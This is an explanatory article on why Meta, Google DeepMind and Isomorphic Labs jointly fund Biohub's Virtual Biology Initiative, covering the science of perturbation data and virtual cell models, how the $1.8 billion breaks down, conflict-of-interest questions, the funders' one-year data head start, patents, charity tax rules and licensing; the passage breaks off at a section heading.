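# Why Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs jointly fund Biohub's open biology data

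## Biohub, its funders and the attempt to model a cell

On 7 October 2026, Meta, Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs together committed $300 million to the Virtual Biology Initiative, a five-year programme of the American nonprofit Biohub. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) says the money will pay for measuring technologies and datasets so that AI models can learn to predict how a cell responds to an intervention such as a drug. The $300 million is part of a $1.8 billion commitment involving two US government agencies. The data will become public after the paying companies have had early access to them.

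### Gene activity and how biologists read it

Almost every cell in a human body carries the same DNA, including roughly 20,000 genes that hold the instructions for making proteins. A nerve cell and a liver cell differ because they use different genes. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, a short-lived molecule that it uses to build the protein. Biologists take a gene to be more active when the cell contains more RNA copies of it. The counts for all the genes give a picture of what the cell is doing, though a rough one, because RNA counts track protein amounts only loosely. This method is practical because laboratories can now count RNA in millions of cells at a time.

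In single-cell RNA sequencing, a laboratory separates a sample into individual cells and attaches a short DNA tag to the RNA inside each one, with a different tag for every cell. It then sequences all the material together, and software sorts the results by tag into a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. The counts in each row are low. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* (Moonen, Claringbould and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 13,700 RNA molecules per cell in a large experiment on immune cells. These are spread over thousands of genes, so a gene can easily show zero in a cell that is using it. Researchers compensate by averaging over hundreds of similar cells.

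For a decade biologists have used the method mostly to build catalogues. The best known is the Human Cell Atlas, which Biohub's *Building a Data Coordination Platform for the Human Cell Atlas* describes as an international effort to map all the cells of the healthy body. CELLxGENE, an online collection that draws on the atlas and other research, held data on nearly 100 million cells by November 2024, according to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2024), the philanthropy behind Biohub.

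Catalogues like these record cells as researchers find them. A model trained on them can learn which genes tend to be active together, but it will struggle to learn cause and effect. Suppose two genes, A and B, are always active in the same cells. A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third gene may drive both, and a chemist who hopes to suppress B by blocking A needs to know which. Perturbation data help to answer this because researchers deliberately change something, for instance by switching off A, and then observe B. Such data are still scarce. 朱 (2026), in *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, adds that the existing data are scattered across separate experiments and databases without a common standard. Biohub therefore insists on "AI-ready" data, with shared formats, labels and identifiers, so that one model can train on many sources at once.

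Perturb-seq is the main technique for producing perturbation data in bulk. *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle et al., 2022) scaled up one version of it to thousands of genes. In this version, researchers give each cell in a mixed pool a short guide molecule that directs a gene-silencing protein to one gene. They later sequence the guide and the cell's RNA together, which reveals which gene they targeted and how the cell's genes responded. Sequencing destroys the cell, so they can't measure the same cell before and after the gene is silenced. Instead, they compare cells with a given gene turned down to control cells in which they silenced nothing.

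One of the genes that Moonen and colleagues turned down in their experiment was TYK2, which carries the instructions for an enzyme that relays signals from interferons, the alarm molecules that cells release during a viral infection. They used CD4+ T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response, from three healthy donors. Turning down TYK2 changed the activity of a set of other genes, including MX1, OAS1, OAS2 and ISG15, which cells normally use to respond to interferon. An approved psoriasis drug, deucravacitinib, blocks the TYK2 enzyme. Turning down a gene is not the same as blocking its protein with a pill, but the experiment gives an idea of what such a drug would disturb inside the cell.

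Moonen and colleagues repeated the procedure for 7,664 genes, using 2.6 million cells. Of the interventions with enough cells to judge, only 12% detectably altered the activity of more than ten genes. A model of the cell therefore has to learn which interventions have little effect as well as which have a large one.

Biohub has already backed a larger map of the same kind of cell. Zhu, Dann and colleagues turned down every gene that these cells use, one at a time, across 22 million cells from four donors and under three stimulation conditions (*Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4+ T cells*). OncoDaily's article *Alex Marson* describes the work as the first instalment of Biohub's Billion Cells Project. Marson, one of the study's senior scientists, told the Gladstone Institutes, the San Francisco research centre where part of the team works, that the map should become a "standard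 lookup table" for the field.

### What a virtual cell would do

The T-cell maps cover only one type of cell and one gene at a time, whereas many diseases and treatments involve several genes at once. The 7,664 genes in the screen by Moonen and colleagues make about 29 million pairs. Testing them all at 400 cells per pair, close to what the team used for each single gene, would take nearly 12 billion cells. Varying the cell type, the donor, the dose of a drug or the time of measurement would take even more. No laboratory will measure every combination, so the hope is that a model trained on a well-chosen part of them can predict the rest.

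Biologists call such a model a virtual cell. Given a description of a cell and a proposed change, it would predict the cell's state afterwards. *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (Bunne, Roohani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how this might work. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative hosted a workshop that contributed to the paper, and several of the paper's authors worked at the Initiative or at Biohub, so it is best read as a statement of ambition by people close to the project.

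In their design, a first neural network turns the measurements of a cell into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that cells in similar states get similar lists. A second network, which they call a manipulator, converts that list into the one the cell would have after the change. A third, a decoder, turns the new list into something a biologist can use, such as a cell-type label or an artificial microscope image. In the earlier example, the model would start with an ordinary T cell, simulate turning TYK2 down, and predict the shift in MX1 and the genes grouped with it. Repeating a known result would prove little, so Bunne and colleagues want the model to predict how cells respond to changes that no one has yet tested in that kind of cell.

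Scientists have previously simulated cells by writing down the rules that govern them. According to the paper, the first model to represent a whole cell was a 2012 model of a small bacterium, which covered all 482 of its genes. This approach has not worked as well for human cells, which have far more parts and in which a small change in one place can have large effects elsewhere. Scientists can train a model on data without knowing the rules in advance, but the model may predict correctly without revealing why. By the paper's own account, its virtual cells may not always identify a mechanism directly. They could still reduce the number of explanations worth testing.

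That narrowing is the main practical attraction, because researchers could screen far more drugs and gene changes on a computer than at the bench, then test only the promising ones there. They could also simulate experiments on cells that hardly grow in a dish. If a model's predictions came with confidence estimates, researchers could use them to decide which measurements would improve the model most, and so how to spend a large data budget. KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push* describes the commercial hope that predictive models could shorten the years that drug development now takes. The most likely time saving is in choosing targets and compounds. Trials in people would still be needed, though fewer hopeless candidates might enter them.

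All this is still a plan, and *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'* (Greenwood, 2026) fairly calls the virtual cell a dream. The article reported in November 2026 on the latest winners of a competition that the Arc Institute, a Californian research nonprofit, holds each year to advance the field.

### Biohub and the April 2026 launch

Priscilla Chan, a former paediatrician, and her husband Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, founded Biohub in 2016. It was part of the science arm of their philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which aimed to help scientists cure, prevent or at least control every disease before 2100. Biohub grew into a network of laboratories in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, known for building tools and datasets that other scientists could use.

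In November 2025, Zuckerberg and Chan promised Biohub the "vast majority" of their philanthropic resources in *An update from our founders* and reduced the older Chan Zuckerberg Initiative to a supporting role. Axios reported in *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* that the shift away from education and housing had upset communities that relied on the earlier projects, including families at a free school in East Palo Alto that was due to close in 2026. Biohub also absorbed EvolutionaryScale, which built AI models of proteins, and made the company's co-founder Alex Rives head of science. Biohub (2025) listed a unified AI model of the cell among its four "grand challenges" and planned to expand its computing tenfold, to 10,000 AI chips, by 2028.

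Biohub is rich by the standards of academic biology. Latent Space's *Biohub for Non-Biologists*, an introduction for software engineers, puts its budget at $1 billion a year. At that rate, the three companies' $300 million would cover less than four months of spending, so Biohub probably did not turn to them just to keep operating.

Biohub is legally separate from Meta and is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. *Biohub牵头打造AI制药数据基建，规模增至18亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, stresses that Biohub does not belong to Meta, but notes that some of its AI technology and staff came from the company. Zuckerberg is on both sides of the new funding arrangement, as co-founder of Biohub and head of Meta, one of the companies funding it.

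Biohub (2026) announced the Virtual Biology Initiative on 29 April 2026 and committed $500 million to it over five years, with $400 million for its own technology and data and $100 million for research elsewhere. It argued that an accurate model of the cell would need "orders of magnitude" more data than existed, more than any one institution could produce, and promised to make the data it generated open and free to scientists everywhere. It cited the Human Genome Project and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, as precedents. Both became valuable because many laboratories contributed to a shared body of data.

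The announcement also invited other funders to join. Biohub had reason to want them, because it could not say how large a target it was raising money for. Rives admitted in Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* that nobody yet knew how quickly models of cells would improve as the data grew. Five months later, three companies had become the initiative's first commercial funders.

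### The three companies

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and builds its own AI models. Of the three funders, it has the closest personal tie to Biohub, through Zuckerberg.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. In biology it is best known for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and was trained largely on structures from the Protein Data Bank.

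Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design drugs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, set it up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said in Biohub's October announcement that the company joined because the work requires data "past the limits of what any single organization can produce today".

Alphabet owns both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, so the rivalry among the three funders is mainly between Meta and Alphabet. Joint funding is still odd for companies that compete this hard in AI. It raises the questions of how their money is arranged alongside the larger public and philanthropic sums, why rivals would share the cost of data that everyone will eventually have, and what each funder gets in return.

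## How the $300 million fits into the $1.8 billion

The $1.8 billion combines four contributions of different kinds. Biohub had pledged $500 million in April. In October the US Department of Energy promised more than $500 million of laboratory work and computing, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, offered datasets that had cost the government more than $500 million to build. The companies' $300 million is the only new private money.

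| Contributor | Amount | New in October 2026? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million over five years | No, it dates from April | Spending on Biohub's own technology and data ($400 million) and on outside research ($100 million) |
| Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Newly announced, but perhaps partly from existing budgets | Measurement, modelling and computing |
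| NIH | More than $500 million | No, this is past federal spending | Existing datasets and repositories |
| Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | $300 million together | Yes | Probably mostly cash |

Both government figures are minimums, so the total is at least $1.8 billion, which may be why Biohub called it "nearly $2 billion" in its headline.

### Biohub's $500 million

Most of Biohub's money will stay inside Biohub. In October Biohub described the $400 million mainly as money for new instruments and methods, including cryo-electron tomography, in which researchers freeze a cell and photograph it from many angles with an electron microscope, and light microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue. Biohub also wants better tools for altering cells, tissues and whole organisms. In April it had said that the same money would also help to generate data, but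 not how much would go to each purpose. The split matters because a new microscope produces no training data until someone runs it on many cells.

The remaining $100 million is for researchers elsewhere and is meant to start a data-generation effort across the whole field.

Spread evenly over five years, the $500 million comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of Biohub's reported annual budget. Biohub has spent a decade developing ways to measure cells, so some of the money may pay for work it would have done anyway.

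### The Department of Energy's contribution

The Department of Energy, a partner in the work, helped start the Human Genome Project and runs national laboratories with equipment that few universities can afford. Biohub says the department will use its exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, along with electron microscopes and automated laboratories. It will also use X-ray and neutron beams, which scatter off a molecule in a pattern that reveals its structure. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, said the facilities taking part will include the Joint Genome Institute and the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory.

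Much of this equipment already exists. The department will need money for staff, materials and running time, but the public figure does not separate new spending from the value of access to machines taxpayers have already bought. This makes the figure hard to compare with a cash contribution of the same amount.

EcoPortal's *El DOE articula esfuerzos con laboratorios nacionales para producir modelos predictivos* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes a memorandum of understanding between the Department of Energy, NIH and Biohub. It says the department's $500 million is for computing infrastructure. Biohub describes the money's purpose more broadly, and is the better source because it is a party to the agreement. Agencies generally use such memoranda to record their intentions, and are rarely obliged by them to spend a particular sum. Congress also sets the department's budget annually,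 so the later years of a five-year promise depend on budgets it has not yet passed.

It is also uncertain how much of the money is new. The department's share runs through the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out the funding announced for the programme in July 2026, which could include the $500 million for cell research. Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026) had already described in February how a team from the national laboratories was starting to build general-purpose AI models of biology under the programme.

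The department's wider research budget is also in dispute. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission. If the reports are right, money for some of the programme's work may be coming from other areas of science. It is therefore safest to say only that the department newly announced the $500 million in October, since the money may not add to federal science spending.

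### The NIH's datasets

The NIH's contribution is the least like cash. The agency promised to bring together existing datasets, national data infrastructure and research programmes, but its release gave no dollar value for them (NIH, 2026). These resources include the National Library of Medicine's repositories, as well as programmes that are already building atlases of the body's cells and tissues. The figure of more than $500 million comes from Biohub's announcement and refers to what the federal government had already spent.

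These datasets would exist without the Virtual Biology Initiative, and researchers can already use many of them. Their cost is also a poor guide to their value for training a model. A laboratory may have spent millions of dollars studying diseased tissue without measuring how the cells respond to a drug.

The NIH will still contribute something useful by working with Biohub to put suitable datasets into common formats. If two laboratories give the same type of cell different names, or count genes in different ways, a model trained on both datasets may learn the differences between the laboratories instead of the biology. Chris Kinsinger, the NIH's assistant director for catalytic data resources, argued in September that progress in biomedicine depends on joining up isolated data resources as well as on AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The standardisation is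 the new part, and it will cost far less than the original experiments did.

The NIH has newer money in related areas. Its *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* puts the amount at more than $1.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined. The mission is the agency's part of the federal programme, and its six research challenges range from predicting living systems to childhood cancer and biological threats, according to NIH's *Bio Genesis Mission*. Adding this amount to the $1.8 billion would be a mistake, because only some of the NIH money bears on models of cells and the two figures may overlap.

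### How much the companies' share amounts to

The companies are paying about 17% of the total ($300 million of $1.8 billion). Without the NIH's past spending, the total is $1.3 billion and their share is 23%. Without Biohub's April pledge as well, the total is the $800 million that the department and the companies first announced in October, and the companies' share is 37.5%.

The last figure best describes the companies' part in the October expansion, though it treats a dollar of supercomputer time as equal to a dollar of cash. Excluding the government's contribution, the companies' $300 million adds 60% to the $500 million that Biohub had committed, and it is three times what Biohub set aside for researchers elsewhere. The companies therefore matter more to the initiative than their 17% of the headline total suggests.

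Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs are investing $300 million between them, though press coverage has made it easy to think that each is paying that amount. Biohub said they were investing it "collectively", and KSL, which carried a Reuters report, used the word "jointly". The $1.8 billion total confirms this, because three payments of $300 million would have brought it to $2.4 billion.

Biohub could receive at most $300 million of the $1.8 billion from the new commercial funders, a sixth of the total. The rest includes Biohub's own $500 million, NIH datasets that the government paid for long ago, and work by the Department of Energy that will draw on its own laboratories. KSL reports that the government-funded work will run in parallel with the work that companies fund. The headline of pharmaphorum's *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026) gives the impression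 that Biohub will receive the full amount, although the article explains that much of the value is not cash.

The companies' $300 million is part of the $1.8 billion, and Biohub, the department and the NIH account for the other $1.5 billion. The opening of *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026) could also be read as saying that the companies' money comes on top of the $1.8 billion.

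In July the U.S. Department of Energy announced that partners had committed more than $800 million to the Genesis Mission as a whole, including computing credits and access to AI models as well as direct funding. That sum has no stated connection with the $800 million that remains after subtracting the older contributions to Biohub's initiative. Such totals often count goods and services along with money.

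### What the companies have agreed to

Biohub announced the companies' contribution as a single sum, and press reports give only that total. An equal split would mean $100 million each, but the real split could be very different, and it would be good evidence of who wanted the deal most. $100 million is a small research expense for Meta or Google, but it would be a serious commitment for Isomorphic Labs, even though the company has raised more than $2 billion, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026).

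The timing is unclear too. Biohub gave a five-year period for the Department of Energy's contribution but none for the companies' money. If the companies pay evenly over the five years of the initiative, Biohub can plan on about $60 million a year. If they pay as each dataset arrives, they can stop funding a project that disappoints them, and Biohub carries more of the risk.

Some of the $300 million may also be computing. Biohub said the $1.8 billion includes "funding, data, computation, and new measurement technology", but didn't say who contributes what. Google rents out computing, and Meta owns a great deal of it. A company that donates computing with a list price of $50 million gives up much less than that if the chips would otherwise sit idle. However, Biohub's wording suggests cash, because it calls the companies "funding partners" and says their investment will create technologies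 and datasets. Most of that work is laboratory experiments, which need chemicals, sequencing and staff.

The word "investing" doesn't make clear what the companies legally get in return. Nobody can buy shares in a charity, so the payment must be some form of gift, membership fee or research contract. Biohub would choose which cells to study and which genes to switch off if the money were an unrestricted gift, but a research contract could let a company specify them. Isomorphic Labs might then steer the work towards cells involved in the diseases it hopes to treat. A pure gift is unlikely, because the commercial funders will get the data before others do. Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, called his company a "founding member" of the initiative, which suggests that the funders may have a formal role, though the phrase could equally be a courtesy.

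### Who owns and controls the funders

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, but it now shares ownership of Isomorphic Labs with outside investors. In May 2026 Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in a round led by the American venture capital firm Thrive Capital, with money from state-backed funds in Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Britain. Those investors expect a return from new drugs, so Isomorphic has its own reasons to want the data and can't simply spend its money on Google's behalf. It is still close to DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis later founded Isomorphic.

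If all three companies paid the same, Alphabet and its affiliate would supply $200 million and Meta $100 million. If the two sides split the total equally, each would supply $150 million.

Zuckerberg co-founded both Meta and Biohub, the recipient of the money. He controls Meta through a class of shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes. The money that he and Chan have promised to Biohub also comes largely from his Meta shares. If the three companies split the $300 million equally, Meta and Biohub would together provide $600 million of the $800 million in private and philanthropic money, or three-quarters.

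Meta and Biohub are also linked through Rives, Biohub's head of science, who led research on AI models of proteins at Meta before he co-founded EvolutionaryScale. That history helps explain why the two would work together easily. It also means Biohub's scientific leadership is dealing with a former employer.

### The conflict of interest and the reply to it

Zuckerberg's position raises a concern for Meta's other shareholders because the company is funding a nonprofit that its chief executive founded and has promised to support from his own fortune. Meta's contributions may reduce the amount he and Chan have to give, and the other shareholders can do little to stop them because he controls the votes.

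A separate concern is whether Biohub is independent of Meta, its founder's company. A charity should serve the public, and US tax law bars it from letting its earnings benefit insiders. If Biohub gave Meta early access to valuable data for less than an outsider would pay, or chose experiments to suit Meta's models, Meta would gain at the public's expense.

US securities rules address the shareholders' concern by requiring a listed company to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which an executive, a director or a close relative of either has a direct or indirect material interest. Meta normally does so in its proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders each spring before their annual meeting. Its 2026 statement came out before the October deal, so the first regular one to cover it would be due in spring 2027.

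Meta may not have to list the payment there, because the rule covers only deals in which an insider has a "material" interest. Biohub has no owners, so Zuckerberg can't receive a dividend from it, and Meta could argue that he has no financial interest in the deal. A critic could answer that relief from a personal funding promise is worth money. The payment is less likely to appear in the notes to Meta's accounts, since even the full $300 million would be under 0.2% of the company's 2024 revenue of about $164 billion. If either document omits the payment, readers could therefore infer little about whether the deal was fair. Approval by directors who do not depend on Zuckerberg would be more reassuring.

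Biohub's supporters can point to its legal separation from Meta, which 杨 stresses. Chan defended Biohub's approach more broadly in an interview carried by KSL, saying, "We have always held this as a community asset, not just for one group". The promise to publish gives that claim some substance, because Meta cannot keep the data to itself permanently if everyone will eventually be able to download it.

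The participation of Alphabet's companies is better evidence. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs have no reason to subsidise Zuckerberg's philanthropy or help Meta, so their willingness to pay suggests that access to the data has real value and that the initiative is more than a way to move Meta's money into its founder's charity. This argument is weaker if the companies' terms differ. If Meta paid $20 million for the same access that cost Isomorphic $100 million, Biohub would have favoured its founder's company. If Meta paid $250 million of the total, its shareholders would have more cause to complain. Biohub could settle much of this by publishing what each company pays and what it gets in return.

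Public unease about Zuckerberg's role began before Meta became a funder. After the April launch, TechRadar's *'Build AI that can accurately represent the full complexity of biology'* asked who would own such datasets and whether readers would trust Zuckerberg with their genetic data. These concerns are about privacy and control, and neither a fair price nor a disclosure to shareholders would resolve them.

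### The scientific partners and Nvidia

Biohub also depends on institutions that appear nowhere in the breakdown of the $1.8 billion. In October it named six research partners:

- the Allen Institute in Seattle, which studies the brain, cells and the immune system and has promised datasets and biological models
- the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, whose scientists did much of the early work on single-cell sequencing and Perturb-seq
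- the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, where part of the team behind the large T-cell map works
- the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain, a leading contributor to the Human Genome Project
- the Human Cell Atlas, which has more than 3,900 members in over 100 countries
- the Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish-based programme that has mapped proteins in human cells and tissues since 2003.

These partners bring expertise, existing data and influence over the standards that other laboratories adopt. Their promise is fairly loose: Biohub said they would work together within the initiative and also through "independent efforts", so they have not merged their research programmes or given Biohub control of them. Some may compete for the $100 million that Biohub has reserved for outside research.

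Biohub's October list of institutions adds Gladstone to those named in April and leaves out the Arc Institute, which runs the annual virtual cell competition. The omission is weak evidence that Arc left, because pharmaphorum still counted it among the participants after the October announcement.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI models, will provide computing and software, Constantin reports. Biohub says more vaguely that Nvidia will "support the initiative to leverage" computing infrastructure, software and technical expertise. That could mean free equipment, a discount or help for a customer buying its chips. The four contributions add up to $1.8 billion without Nvidia, so Biohub does not appear to have counted Nvidia's help in the total.

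*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* also lists Google and Nvidia, which made earlier agreements with the U.S. Department of Energy under the Genesis Mission. Meta was not on that list, so Biohub's initiative gives it a connection to the department's biology work that Google already had through its earlier agreement.

The balance among the funders may soon change. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps donors find scientific projects, is looking for more money for data generation. Rives said in the report KSL carried that Biohub would approach pharmaceutical companies and philanthropies next. A few large drug companies could contribute as much as the first three commercial funders and would make the initiative less dependent on two technology groups.

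## How the funders' head start works and what the public gets afterwards

Commercial funders of the Virtual Biology Initiative can use the data they pay for before the public can. In interviews about the October announcement, Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, told Reuters (in a report carried by KSL) that Biohub has "embargo periods" with these companies, after which the data become a public scientific resource. He told Axios that the companies get one year of exclusive access, as Constantin reports. Data from the government-funded work will have no such delay.

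### From experiment to public release

Suppose a commercial funder pays for a screen of liver cells. Drug companies are interested in these cells because the liver breaks down many medicines and is often the organ that medicines damage. A laboratory would use Perturb-seq to turn down genes in the cells and produce a table of gene counts.

Biohub would then standardise the table by giving it the same labels as its other datasets and adding details such as the time of measurement and the donor's age. In October Biohub said it and its partners were building a single point of access, so a user should be able to find this table alongside the others.

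Biohub would then give the table to the commercial funders, who could train models on it and look for genes worth targeting with a drug. A year later, Biohub would publish the table, and universities and rival companies could download it. If the funders received a rough version before Biohub finished standardising it, their lead would be longer than a year.

Some people outside the three companies will probably see the data during that year. Biohub's scientists build their own models of cells and can hardly avoid using data that their colleagues produce. If they publish a model trained on the liver screen during the year, the public will get some of the benefit early. If an outside laboratory ran the experiment, its scientists might have to delay publishing their paper until the head start ends, because many journals expect authors to release the data behind a paper.

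### Which data the companies see first

China's *Science and Technology Daily*, citing Axios, reports that the exclusive year covers data the commercial partners helped develop, and that release times and conditions may vary by dataset. If so, Biohub could immediately publish any data it funds from its own $500 million. The companies supply about a sixth of the $1.8 billion, so most of the initiative's data could avoid the delay.

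The embargo rule is unclear for data with mixed funding. A company might pay for the cells and the sequencing while Biohub supplies a new instrument and the Department of Energy processes the results on a supercomputer. Rives said that company-funded data would be embargoed and government-funded work would not, but did not say what happens when a dataset is funded by both. If any company money triggers the delay, the embargo could cover far more than a sixth of the data, even though the companies contribute only $300 million.

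It is also not public whether each company sees all the data or only the datasets it paid for. This matters most to Meta, because Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs have close ties and might exchange what they receive. Biohub also wants drug companies to join, and one that joined in 2028 would presumably ask for early access to datasets the first three had already funded.

In April, Biohub promised to make the data it generated "open and freely available" to scientists worldwide. It gave no release date and did not mention early access for companies. Most readers would have expected prompt release, so the head start qualifies that promise, although Biohub still intends to publish the data.

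Biohub had already announced a similar arrangement in January, for a joint dataset with the Arc Institute and Tahoe Therapeutics, a company that builds AI models of cells to design drugs (Biohub, 2026). Tahoe was to measure more than 120 million cells across 225,000 combinations of drug and patient sample. The three organisations planned to share the results among themselves first and release them later, without saying when. Outsiders can at least plan around a fixed one-year wait.

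### When the first data could become public

Rives told Reuters that a first dataset should be ready in about a year, or around October 2027. If companies paid for it and their one-year head start begins when Biohub delivers it, the public would get it around October 2028. Biohub has not said publicly when the head start begins, and the date could move by months in either direction. The six-month gaps in the table below are illustrative.

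| Possible arrangement for the first dataset | Public release | Funders' actual lead |
|---|---|---|
| The year starts when Biohub delivers the whole dataset in October 2027 | October 2028 | 12 months |
| Biohub delivers in batches, and the year starts with the last batch, six months after the first | April 2029 | Up to 18 months |
| The year starts when the laboratory finishes measuring, six months before delivery | April 2028 | 6 months |
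| No company paid for the dataset | October 2027 | None |

The last row could apply, because Rives did not say who was funding the first dataset. Biohub might prefer to start with one it can publish immediately.

A company-funded dataset that Biohub delivers in April 2031, five years after the launch, would reach the public in April 2032. Rives expects accurate predictive models within five years of the October 2026 announcement. If he is right, when such models first appear, the commercial funders may be training on data that nobody outside the initiative can use yet.

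The funders' lead will last beyond the first year because new datasets will keep arriving. If Biohub delivers the same amount of company-funded data every year from October 2027, the funders will have twice as much of it as the public after two years and a third more after four. Biohub hopes to produce data much faster as its instruments improve. If the amount delivered doubles every year, the funders will still have more than twice as much as the public after four years (15 units against 7), because the newest year's data will exceed all the earlier data combined.

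### What a company keeps after the year ends

Publication gives outsiders the measurements, but a company that trained a model on the liver screen can keep the model private. The terms of the head start could require funders to publish their models, but no such condition appears in Rives' account or Biohub's announcements. Google DeepMind's history suggests that it would restrict access to its model. It developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, trained it largely on public protein structures, and later released the trained model to academics for non-commercial use only.

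A funder can also keep promising drug targets to itself. It might notice that reducing one gene's activity protects liver cells from a toxin, repeat the experiment in its own laboratory, and start designing a drug before outsiders have seen the first result. It can also learn which measurements improved its model and which were a waste of money, and use that to decide what to fund next.

Patents are the longest-lasting advantage the funders can gain from their head start. A company can't patent a natural fact, such as the finding that turning down TYK2 quiets a cell's response to interferon, but it can patent a new molecule that blocks the TYK2 enzyme or a method of treating a disease with that molecule. A patent office will refuse a claim that earlier public information already reveals or makes obvious. A dataset becomes part of that information once Biohub publishes it, so the funders have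 a year before then to file claims that the data might later block.

Outsiders may not see those filings for some time, because a US patent application normally stays secret for 18 months. If a funder filed in September 2028, a month before the release, the application would become public in March 2030. A university team could download the data in October 2028 and work on the same target for well over a year without knowing that someone else had applied to patent a treatment.

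AI models can go through several generations in a year, which limits the value of the funders' one-year head start. A model trained in 2027 may be out of date by the time the data are public, and rivals will then train better ones on the same data. A funder gains more if it uses its model during the year, for example to choose drug targets.

Getting from a target to an approved medicine commonly takes ten years or more, and about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. A year's head start is a small part of that time, and most of the targets that funders pick won't lead to a medicine. But the first company to file a patent can shut rivals out of a particular molecule, and an extra year's sales of a successful drug can exceed the whole $300 million. A patent's 20 years run from filing, so a company that files too early, with little evidence, uses up part of its protection before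 it has anything to sell. The head start is therefore probably worth most to a company that can test targets quickly in its own laboratory.

### The tax rule on research for companies

Biohub is a charity, and US tax law discourages charities from keeping research private for a company's benefit. How that law applies to Biohub depends on contracts that are not public.

Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5), reproduced by the tax law publisher Tax Notes, requires a scientific charity to do research in the public interest. Research qualifies if the results, including any patents, are available to the public on a "nondiscriminatory basis", or if the charity does the work for a government body. It also qualifies if it is directed toward benefiting the public. The IRS, the US tax authority, gives the example of research that a charity publishes in a form available to interested people. If research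 qualifies in this third way, the regulation lets a company that sponsors it own the patents.

In *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), the IRS held that company-sponsored research is in the public interest if the charity publishes the results, with all the relevant information, in good time. If the charity withholds publication or delays it "significantly beyond the time reasonably necessary to establish ownership rights", the IRS treats the research as an unrelated business, and the charity may owe tax on any profit from it.

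The ruling's summary gives no number of months, so a one-year head start could be defended or challenged. Biohub can argue that it will publish everything and that a year is a reasonable time to find an invention, test it and file for a patent. An official could reply that companies can often file within a few months, and that training an AI model has nothing to do with establishing ownership rights. A year looks defensible, but three years would be much harder to justify, so Biohub has a legal reason to resist if a future funder asks for longer.

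If Biohub lost the argument, it would probably owe only a modest amount of tax. The federal tax is 21% of profit, and Biohub would make little profit on money it spent on experiments. The tax code also exempts research income at an organisation that exists mainly to do fundamental research and makes the results freely available to the general public. Biohub could try to rely on that exemption, though the IRS might ask whether results are "freely available" while only paying companies can see them.

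Biohub's charitable status seems safe too. If the companies pay evenly over five years, their $60 million a year will be about 6% of Biohub's reported budget. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017) refused charitable status to an organisation that mainly did sponsored work, running clinical trials for drug companies, and had ties to a for-profit medical practice. Biohub is producing general measurements of cells and has promised to publish them, which is very different from testing a company's product under contract.

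### The terms of public release

Once the year is over, the licence determines what people can do with the data, and Biohub's existing resources are the best guide to its terms. CELLxGENE uses a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the data, and sell products based on it, if they credit the source. TranscriptFormer, a model of gene activity that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative released in 2025, has a similarly permissive software licence. Reuters' *Biohub launches AI world model to accelerate drug discovery* (2026) describes the protein model that Biohub launched in May as open-source.

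EvolutionaryScale, Rives' former company, set stricter terms when it released a small version of its ESM3 protein model in 2024, barring commercial use. A similar restriction on the cell data would let universities study the data but shut out drug start-ups, which could never catch up with the commercial funders. If Biohub keeps to the CELLxGENE terms, start-ups will get the data only a year after the funders.

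A permissive licence also means that users don't have to give anything back. A company could train a model on the public data combined with its own, then sell access to the model. Biohub could instead choose a licence that requires users to share what they build, but drug companies would probably avoid data with that condition. Lawyers disagree about whether such a requirement applies to a trained model, and it would be hard to enforce in the United States because copyright does not protect facts such as gene counts.

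Even with a generous licence, some users will get more from the data than others. A billion cells with 3,000 active genes each produce three trillion counts, which would take up roughly ten terabytes. A university laboratory can store that much but would find it much harder to train a large model on it repeatedly. High-resolution images of cells would take up far more space. When the head start ends, Meta and Google will still have much more computing power than most of the public.

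### Donors and controlled access

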